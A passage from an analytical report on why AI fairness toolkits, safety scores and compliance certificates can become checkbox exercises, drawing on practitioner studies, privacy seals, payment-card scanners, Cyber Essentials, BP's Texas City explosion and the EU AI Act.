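*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) is the study that came closest to isolating a toolkit's effect. The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners while giving them realistic tasks. Ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. They examined whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had a tutorial on Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and then worked on a similar model that predicted how much medical care people would use. The other 20 already knew one of the toolkits and did only the first task.

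Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed metrics against one another and against accuracy, and considered remedies. The toolkit may not account for all of this improvement, because the researchers had also questioned participants about harms they had missed. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

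Many participants then stopped too early. Six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience of fairness and two of the 11 with a lot of experience took the toolkit at face value. They applied every available metric without considering whether it suited the task, and declared the model satisfactory once some metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. The drop from six in ten to two in 11 suggests experience helps, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

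Running many metrics makes it easy to find one that the model passes. Suppose an unfair model has a 10 percent chance of passing any single metric. If 20 metrics were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the pass can't tell how many metrics the model failed. The person who picked that metric may not be dishonest, because someone who doesn't know what the metrics mean has no good reason to prefer one that the model failed.

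Of the practitioners with greater fairness experience, 55 percent voiced concerns about the toolkits, worrying that people would misinterpret metrics, trust mitigation too much or lose sight of the wider problem. One said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Another, by contrast, thought the toolkits' main benefit, beyond the many options they offer, was making people realise that no fixed procedure produces a fair model.

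### Who stops at the checkbox

Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between users of the two toolkits in how they thought about harms. How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on their meaning, as did 70 percent of the newcomers who had encountered them briefly in the interview. All ten people who had discussed fairness with researchers or multidisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the use case.

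These ten participants may have been more critical to begin with, since people who care about fairness are more likely to seek out such discussions. Four participants had taken machine learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, yet they did not reflect on any harm during their interviews. A fifth, who had learned through case studies, identified several harms. Five people are too few to judge a teaching method, but their answers suggest that attending a course is poor evidence of competence.

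Employers also influence how thoroughly practitioners look for harms. Participants said their organisations often set no requirements about harm, gave them no time to investigate it, and left it unclear who was responsible. Some thought developers should be responsible because they know the system best. Others named senior managers, an ethics committee or whoever had requested the model. Participants often said they could draw attention to harms, but whoever had requested the model made the final decision on deployment.

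One developer argued that other developers should do the checks because, "once you get to the developers' boss, they don't know code". If so, a careless choice of metric will probably get through the approval meeting, because the boss sees that the model passed and has no way to ask about the metrics it failed.

### Harms that no metric covers

A fairness metric compares a model's outputs for different groups. In the study's second task, an insurance company wanted to use predictions of medical care to set its prices. A toolkit could show whether the predictions were equally accurate for men and women, but not whether an insurer ought to charge people more because a model predicts they will fall ill. Balayn and colleagues list other harms that the metrics don't measure, including offensive categories in the data, invasions of privacy, poor working conditions for the people who label data,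 and environmental damage from training.

In the study, the toolkits seemed neither to increase nor to reduce attention to harms beyond unfair outputs. Some participants feared that toolkits make people forget these harms, but the study found no evidence of this. The toolkits narrowed some people's idea of fairness to a set of metrics, but people were mostly not considering the wider harms beforehand.

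Without a toolkit's prompting, developers vary widely in what they worry about. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) interviewed 30 developers about unfair distribution, unsuitable datasets, task definition and models' energy use. They found misconceptions, questionable practices and no common standard in what developers worried about or did. The study shares two authors and much of its design with the 2023 one, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation. For a deployer, this variation means that two suppliers can both report having considered harm when they considered quite different things.

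Some developers expect users to catch whatever their tests miss. Several interviewees in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) accepted that a model might be biased but thought it could still be safe to deploy because its users could override it. Two thought those users were capable enough to need no supporting tools. This is risky because users may follow wrong predictions, as the radiologists and nursing students did. One interviewee who shared that concern was working with designers to make the model's uncertainty more visible.

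Developers and users can each rely on the other to catch problems. The developer counts on the user to notice what the metrics left out, while the user may assume the metrics covered everything. Both have a reasonable-sounding excuse to check less, so a biased model can go undetected.

### What had changed by 2025

Kaur and Deng observed their participants before toolkits were common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies. The studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, cover fairness, privacy, explanation and safety.

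In many of the early studies, practitioners had done no fairness testing, or had tested only after a public incident or when a concerned colleague urged them to. Many practitioners in studies since 2023 had established procedures. They used toolkits such as Fairlearn in their daily work and adapted them to their own products. One study described fairness testing as "habitual" for some developers. Some companies judged employees' performance partly on whether they produced good documentation.

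Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so some of the change could come from who agreed to take part. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which is better evidence of a change in attitudes than of a change in products.

Misuse continued as the tools spread. According to Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, more than 120 of the studies found that even practitioners responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found people misreading plots and trusting them too much, as Kaur's participants had. Practitioners also confused basic metrics, including disparate impact and equal opportunity, which gave conflicting results for the shortlist. Someone who confuses these two could report a pass on one as a pass on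 the other.

A lack of expertise appeared as a problem in 120 of the 161 studies, but this does not mean that three-quarters of teams lack expertise. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore give good evidence of how toolkits go wrong, but poor evidence of how often they do or whether a team builds a fairer model with a toolkit than it would have without one.

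The review is also not an independent check on the earlier work. All nine of its authors have published studies of the kind it covers, and some co-wrote the Kaur, Deng and Balayn studies. Five work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft originally developed Fairlearn. The review nevertheless reports many failures of such tools, which would be unexpected if its authors wanted to promote them.

### Work done for the record

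Lack of skill only partly explains checkbox assurance. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than developing and releasing products. In two recent studies, practitioners could have investigated bias further, but deadlines left time only for surface-level checks. Several others found that documentation had become just a compliance task, and that people feared their own work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

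The clearest examples come from finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. The few studies of these fields found that organisations often formally required fairness testing to signal their commitment, but rarely supplied systematic support or staff with the expertise to do it. A deployer could therefore truthfully record that fairness testing was mandatory and complete even if nobody had been able to choose a suitable metric.

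Pressure to comply also has benefits. Practitioners told researchers that existing and expected regulation helped them persuade managers to pay for this work, especially in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Some said customer demand helped in the same way. Testing may not happen at all unless someone outside the team asks for evidence, but the team has little reason to do more than produce a document if that is all outsiders ask for.

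Appealing to profit carries the same risk. Practitioners often win support for responsible AI by saying that it protects a company's reputation and reduces later costs. Several studies in the review warn that this can turn the work into branding, and two describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harms. Toolkits suit this use well because they produce numbers and charts whether or not anyone acts on them.

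### The case for tools and checklists

Without tools, fairness work can depend on luck. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Many said their teams found problems by chance, or because one committed colleague kept raising them. Those colleagues risked being seen as slowing everyone down and worried about their careers.

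Participants thought a checklist could make fairness an official part of the work. One explained that when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Another wanted a "big red button" that anybody could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. A compulsory question at a fixed point in the project gives junior employees a reason to speak up that does not depend on courage.

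One participant said this had already happened with accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a product. Teams at the company had once released products despite accessibility problems, but they began to hold releases back after the company introduced formal checks. This is one person's account, and management support may have mattered as much as the checks.

Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 praised toolkits for letting them start without building everything from scratch. One of Balayn's participants also expected a quick check to reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Anyone who wants to abandon toolkits because people misuse them should compare that misuse with the time before toolkits, when many teams tested nothing.

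The people Madaio and colleagues consulted also feared that highly procedural work would lead teams to treat fairness as a procedure and believe they could guarantee a fair system by completing every item on a checklist. One said that if a checklist asked whether the team had reached a certain number, "it becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". Another pointed out that product managers earn rewards for appearing to have done the right thing.

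One participant proposed giving a vice-president a quarterly list that rated every product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. This would bring fairness to the attention of someone who could provide staff and time. It would also give each manager a strong reason to turn a red mark green in the easiest way, which with a toolkit may mean changing the metric. Participants wanted fairness to count in performance reviews but feared what people would do once it did, and both views seem right.

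Teams using the checklist from the workshops are supposed to define their own fairness criteria, examine the system's purpose for possible harms, and seek the views of people the system will affect. The checklist contains no thresholds. Its items are harder to game than a target ratio, but also harder for a manager to verify, because teams can complete an item with either a thoughtful answer or an empty one. Participants expected two of the most important items, consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after release, to be among the hardest to carry out.

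A general checklist must also fit the system in question. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt one. Adapting a checklist could help a team agree on its aims and develop a shared language for fairness, but employers tended not to recognise or reward the work. The paper also recounts an earlier case in which a team reused a documentation template for a dataset that seemed similar to the previous one. The template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant, so the team could complete every field and still omit important information.

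Neither checklist study measured whether the resulting systems were fairer. In the 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues asked practitioners only what they wanted and feared, and planned to test the checklist with product teams later. The evidence therefore supports using checklists to start a conversation and protect the person who starts it, but not as proof that a team reached a good decision.

### From shortlists to chatbots

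Most of the 161 studies concern systems that classify people or predict something about them, but most deployers who consult a safety dashboard today are choosing a language model. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe work on generative AI as substantially under-studied and leave open whether the older findings apply to it. The tools' limits clearly still apply. IBM recommends AI Fairness 360 only for allocating resources or assessing risk where groups are clearly defined, which excludes most uses of a chatbot.

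Suppose a lender compares a chatbot's replies to customers from two groups. To calculate a ratio, someone must first decide which replies count as favourable. If the lender counts any reply that invites the customer to apply, and the chatbot invites 95 of 100 people in one group and 90 of 100 in the other, the ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.80 threshold. The ratio would be the same even if the chatbot recommended the cheapest loan to one group and a more expensive one to the other. If a judge model decides which replies are favourable, its instructions also affect the ratio but aren't visible in it.

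Practitioners in the reviewed studies had trouble defining a fair output when a model can produce many different outputs. Those working on conversational systems said existing toolkits were poor at assessing toxic or invented answers, emotional manipulation and unsuitable tone. They wanted tests of whole conversations, which standard fairness software largely lacks. UX researchers, who study how people use a product, and policy officers found generative systems more opaque than earlier models. The people best placed to notice harm to users may therefore be less able to test for it.

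Some newer tools help people think about harms before there is anything to score. In 2024, Wang and colleagues worked with ten industry practitioners to design one of them, Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms from a language model while still building a prototype. Such a tool could draw attention to harms that no metric covers, though people can also treat a list of possible harms as a form to complete.

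Responsibility for testing a language model is also split between the provider and the deployer. The provider knows how it built the model but may have no data on the deployer's customers. The deployer may have that data, including the sensitive details needed to compare groups, but know little about the model's design. Unless they cooperate, the provider can test the model only for the general public, and the deployer has to infer from the model's outputs why its customers get different answers.

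## What security certificates and industrial safety scores have shown

AI safety scores are too new for anyone to have compared them with years of accidents. Computer security and the oil industry have relied on certificates and safety scores for much longer, and researchers and investigators have checked some of these against what the companies did.

### How a certificate is made

A certificate starts with a standard, which lists what an organisation must do. The organisation chooses which of its systems to put forward (the scope) and pays an assessor to compare them with the standard and write a report. If the result is good enough, the organisation gets a badge to show on its website and in its bids for contracts, and this badge is all that most customers see.

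Every step of certification can leave a gap between what a certificate suggests and how well a company is protected. The standard itself may omit the risk that matters most to a customer. For example, Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, requires five basic protections against common attacks, but its designers never meant it to stop a skilled attacker targeting a specific company.

A certificate's scope may leave out an organisation's weakest systems. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, lets an organisation certify a single office or product. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) includes a survey of 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the five basic protections that Cyber Essentials requires. Narrow scope may be one reason. Another is that ISO 27001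 lets organisations choose protections based on their own view of the risks.

An assessor may be reluctant to fail a client who can go elsewhere, and more than 340 firms issue Cyber Essentials certificates. The assessor may also have little evidence to review. For the basic certificate, the assessor reviews the applicant's answers to an online questionnaire, which a board member has signed. Only the more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes independent tests of the applicant's systems. An assessment report can also list exceptions and describe a single date, but the badge shows neither the exceptions nor the date.

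### Security theatre and decoupling

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He later defended some of them, such as the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies. Abductions are so rare that the bracelets prevent very few, but they calm parents whose fear exceeds the danger. Reassurance can therefore make people's sense of risk more accurate if they start out too worried, but it does harm when they are already too confident.

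In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal compliance from what it does in practice. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules and offices partly because regulators, investors and other outsiders expect them. When those rules get in the way of daily work, an organisation may keep them for outsiders while its staff carry on as before. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company can hold every safety meeting its policy requires and never change a product as a result.

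Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls are supposed to improve. Records of controls are easier to check than the work itself. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews each of its AI systems every quarter but never ask whether a review has stopped a launch.

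To detect decoupling, researchers need a measure of practice that is independent of the certificate. Such measures are hard to get, but researchers have obtained them in studies of websites and online shops.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, websites could pay to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, a branch of the Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints in the United States. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites and compared those with seals to those without. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs to check for spyware.

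| | Sites rated untrustworthy | All sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, since untrustworthy sites had a strong reason to seek the seal and lax checks let them get it.

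A seal should raise a reader's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe certified 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. A reader who saw the seal should therefore have multiplied their odds that the site was untrustworthy by about 2.2.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants did not earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor measured something other than compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which covered how a site disclosed and used personal information. Those rules allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week, so a site could follow them and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged the mismatch but argued that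 users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, in which case even a correctly awarded seal could mislead them.

Complex websites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, which might have made TRUSTe's members look worse than they were. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, and the TRUSTe sites were still significantly less trustworthy. TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

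BBBOnLine did better, probably because it required more. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. Only three of its member sites were untrustworthy, a number so small that its advantage over uncertified sites could be chance, but the full comparison gave no sign of TRUSTe's problem. Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

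A worthless seal may persist because customers are slow to learn to ignore it. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were later rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These totals include sites outside the main comparison. Edelman suggests that the good early members gave the seal a reputation that worse ones then benefited from. The trend is only approximate, because Edelman had to apply recent ratings to earlier years.

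### A shop built to fail

Online shops that take card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A scanning company tests each shop's website from outside every quarter, and the shop fills in a questionnaire about whatever the scan can't reach. Only shops with more than a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside. The other six, such as storing customers' card security codes, were inside the shop's database, where only an audit or an honestly answered questionnaire would reveal them. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, and when the shop failed a scan, they fixed only what they had to fix to pass and ordered another.

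| Scanner | Approved by the card industry | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| C | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| D | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even the best scanner missed a weakness in the administrator's login page that scores 9.8 out of 10 on a common severity scale. Price was a poor indicator of quality, since Scanner C cost six times as much as Scanner D but gave identical results because D used C's technology.

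The scanners' limited ability to find flaws explains only part of this. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the industry's own guidelines. Four reported the problem and certified the shop anyway. The experiment does not establish why, though customers who fail have a reason to switch to another scanning company. Scanner A reported a flaw that did not exist, so the researchers had to change sound code to pass, which would have cost a real shop money without making it more secure.

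Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 less intrusive tests on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. However, the researchers only assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63 percent of sites, was a failure to check scripts loaded from elsewhere, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. More serious problems were rarer. Sensitive information could be sent without encryption on 14 percent of sites, and none used a default database password.

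### When the rules or the report are at fault

An organisation can follow every rule and still be insecure, so stricter scanners would not solve the whole problem. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) identified 148 security problems that remain under perfect compliance with three US standards. Experts at partner organisations assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own organisations, and judged that another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

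The problems varied in severity, and a weakness does not always lead to a successful attack. But the compliance experts confirmed that organisations commonly use these standards literally as checklists. *Compliance Cautions* also reports that no clearly defined process exists for reporting faults to a standard's publishers, so errors can remain for years.

Other organisations treat a standard as a minimum. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, studied organisations that add their own measures to fill the gaps they see. Customers can't identify these organisations by their certificates, because those that only meet the standard receive the same one.

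In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes similarities between reports to standard industry templates. It adds that several clients have announced they are moving to rivals.

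The Delve allegations are unproven, but they illustrate how little a customer can learn from one report, because a genuine report based on a template may look the same as a fabricated one. Liability for a flawed certificate may also fall on the companies that relied on it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the US Department of Energy (2007). Workers restarting a tall tower used to separate liquids overfilled it while an instrument that could read only the bottom few feet indicated that the level was falling. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent and exploded. The refinery's problem involved neither a badge nor fabricated safety figures.

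Before the explosion, BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) investigated the company's five US refineries. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, it concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

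A company's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major accident rises. US companies usually report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people. Suppose a refinery's staff work 4 million hours a year and its annual injuries drop from 40 to 20, so the rate falls from 2.0 to 1.0. If poor maintenance meanwhile raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 2 to 5 percent, the injury rate won't reflect the added risk until an explosion happens. Even at 5 percent, the refinery has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.95¹⁰).

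Personal injuries and explosions also have different causes, so a handrail that prevents falls won't stop a corroded pipe from failing. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* lists problems that consultants found for the panel, including thinning pipe walls that had been ignored, overdue equipment tests, and near misses the company had failed to learn from.

BP could have counted overdue tests and near misses, which are far more common than explosions and so give earlier warning. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, called on BP to adopt new indicators of safety performance, improve its incident reporting, and appoint a board member with expertise in process safety. BP's board needs that expertise because new indicators can fail too. For example, managers judged on overdue tests can rush the tests or extend the deadlines, and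 someone without the expertise may not notice.

BP's injury rate was a reasonable measure of injuries but a poor measure of process safety. Because injuries really had fallen, managers were probably more tempted to treat the rate as evidence of process safety. A deployer would make the same mistake by treating a real fall in the attack success rate as evidence about risks the test doesn't cover.

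### What Cyber Essentials can and cannot prove

Basic standards can still reduce losses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its predecessor developed Cyber Essentials after studying attacks on several large organisations. They judged that each attack would have been stopped by at least one of five protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access controls and malware defences.

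These protections did well in tests. Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, which the government commissioned, cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In 2015, they analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the protections mitigated 99 percent of them. In 2019, they examined 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The protections fully mitigated 69 percent and partly mitigated another 29 percent.

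These studies support the protections more than the certificate, because a certified company may not have all of them in place. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) counts 28,989 certificates awarded that year but only 5,799 businesses that achieved the Plus version, so most certificates rested on the applicant's own answers. An IT manager at Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, told the evaluators that when the company assessed itself, it thought it already met about 90 percent of the requirements. The outside assessment for Plus later found things that "weren't quite right".

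The government's main evidence for the certificate comes from insurance. The NCSC reported in 2022 that certified small and medium-sized companies were 60 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The reported reduction in claims was 80 percent a year later and 92 percent by October 2024. In a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cyber security minister said the government could now "prove" the scheme's value. In February 2026, the government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* repeated the 92 percent figure, adding "proving it works".

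The figure does not prove that. Anne W of the NCSC explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that the data come from the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification. Pye Tait Consulting describes the comparison group for the 80 percent figure as organisations with the same policy but no certificate. This comparison rules out differences in coverage as an explanation, but not differences between the organisations.

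Suppose that a careful company has a 1 percent chance of making a claim in a year, a careless one has a 10 percent chance, and certification changes neither. If careful companies are more likely to get certified, the insurer might see this:

| Of every 100 companies | Careful | Careless | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Not certified | 20 | 80 | 8.2 |

In an invented example, certified companies make 77 percent fewer claims even though the certificate prevented none, because companies that were already better protected were more likely to get certified. There are reasons to expect some of this selection effect in practice. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts take-up at less than 1 percent of eligible organisations, so those that apply are unusual. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders how far they would have adopted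 each protection without the scheme, and their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10.

Those answers may be too high, because people tend to overestimate what they would have done unprompted. Some organisations told the evaluators that certification had exposed weaknesses they had missed. One large company said it would not have kept track of 500 to 600 ageing machines without the scheme. The certificate therefore probably prevents some losses, but the insurance data can't establish how many.

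A better test would follow the same companies before and after certification. Another would compare companies that needed the certificate for a contract to similar companies that did not. The second comparison is feasible because 35 percent of the certificate holders surveyed had first applied mainly to meet government contract requirements.

Selection effects are less of a problem for a customer choosing a supplier. If careful companies are the ones that get certified, a certificate identifies them, whether or not certification made them careful. But once customers and governments insist on certificates, careless companies have a reason to get them too, and the certificates may become less informative unless assessors turn those companies away.

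The survey also gives some evidence that certificates don't make organisations complacent. Certificate holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 91 percent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against common attacks, but they could still have become more concerned about other attacks. The evaluators recruited holders largely through the firms that had certified them, and those who took part may have cared more about security than those who did not.

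People who rely on the certificate may behave differently from those who earn it. Of the certificate holders surveyed, 61 percent said they were more likely to choose certified suppliers, and 48 percent spent less time checking them. That saves money if the certificate covers what they would have checked. Only 8 percent had noticed a fall in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, while 35 percent had not and 57 percent could not tell. In the 2024 speech, the minister said the government knew that organisations that required the certificate had fewer incidents through third parties. The survey provides little support for that claim, though other data may.

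### When a certificate carries information

Assessors who depend on their clients' fees have a reason to pass them, but their assessments can still be useful. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged the sites they certified, up to about $8,000 and $7,000 a year respectively, with different results. BP funded the Baker panel, which still found serious deficiencies at BP's refineries. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible". Merritt was not a neutral judge, since her board had asked for the panel. But because the board had made that request publicly, it was hard for BP to replace the panel with a friendlier one, the way a shop can replace its scanner.

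Microsoft ranks the models on Foundry and earns money when customers use the platform, so it benefits if the catalogue as a whole looks safe. It has less reason to favour one model over another if it earns similar amounts from each.

A certificate is also more informative if the people who would bear the loss decide what it covers. The free insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials is available only if the certificate covers the entire organisation, so a company can't certify only its safest office and insure the rest. The publisher of an AI safety score usually decides what to test, while the deployer and its customers bear the loss. A hospital that buys an AI system could instead require tests of the whole product, including its filters and its access to patients' records.

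A pass provides little information when almost every system passes. If a check passes 99 percent of sound systems and 95 percent of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is bad by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which hardly changes the risk. A check that fails many systems is useful only if it fails bad systems more often than sound ones. TRUSTe had a 12 percent rejection rate, yet its members were less trustworthy than other sites.

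Some AI scores contain parts that no model can fail. All four of the bank's models received the same marks on VERA's privacy and robustness checks. A ranking always puts some model first, even if every model on it is unsafe for the intended use. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards is more useful in this respect because a model can fail it, though only on the known attacks it covers.

Finally, somebody has to check the certificate against outcomes. The payment card industry approves scanning companies only after they pass a test on a trial system, yet all four approved scanners in the experiment certified the flawed shop. An initial test is therefore not enough, and repeated tests with hidden flaws would give scanners a reason to stay strict.

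Deployers could compare safety scores with later incidents, but only for the systems they approved. Publishers of safety scores could fill that gap by also testing systems with known faults, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop, and reporting how many were rated green.

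## How laws and purchasing rules turn a score into a sign-off

When a law or purchasing rule requires evidence about an AI system, the vendor usually supplies a number and the deployer files it. Everyone can meet the requirement without anyone deciding whether the number is good enough for the intended use. Three sets of rules show how often someone has to make that decision.

| | EU AI Act | New York City's Local Law 144 | US health software rule |
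|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Instructions stating a high-risk system's accuracy, limits and risks | A yearly bias audit of a hiring tool | 31 facts about a predictive tool |
| Who supplies it | The provider | An auditor hired by the employer | The software developer |
| Minimum score | None, but accuracy must be "appropriate" | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | In force since July 2023 | Repeal takes effect by 1 January 2027 |

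### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. A chatbot that explains a bank's opening hours is not high-risk. These duties would apply to most models on a safety ranking only if a company built them into a high-risk system.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, how the provider measured that accuracy, what could lower it, and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

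That last detail can change the decision. Suppose a credit-scoring system correctly assesses 94 percent of applicants over 30 and 79 percent of younger ones. If 80 percent of the test cases were over 30, the provider can truthfully report an accuracy of 91 percent. At a bank where 40 percent of applicants are over 30, the system's accuracy would be 85 percent. The bank could discover this only from separate figures for each age group or from its own tests.

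Before the bank gets the system, someone must judge it, usually the provider. The provider must decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and for most high-risk systems outside regulated products it also assesses its own compliance. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises the Act for trusting providers to do this largely without outside involvement.

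Article 14 explicitly names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, and override or stop the systems. Awareness may not be enough, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The article also protects against over-reliance only while the system is in use, so it covers a loan officer reading a credit score but not the manager who approved the system after reading that it was 91 percent accurate.

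Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Most of these duties begin once the system is running. A deployer could fulfil them all without recording why it considered the stated accuracy good enough.

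Article 27 also requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The bank would have to do this, but a private employer that ranks job applicants usually would not. Under the Act, the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire for the assessment. The questionnaire could prompt a bank to consider harms it would have missed, but the bank could also complete it with little thought.

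### A postponement until December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

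According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to all deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they must only take measures to help staff develop it.

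Another change lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this. A bank now has more legal freedom to test a system on its own customers, but a weaker duty to employ people who can interpret the results.

### COMPL-AI and the missing standards

The delay in writing standards matters because a provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. Benchmark scores from an unofficial framework don't give a provider that presumption.

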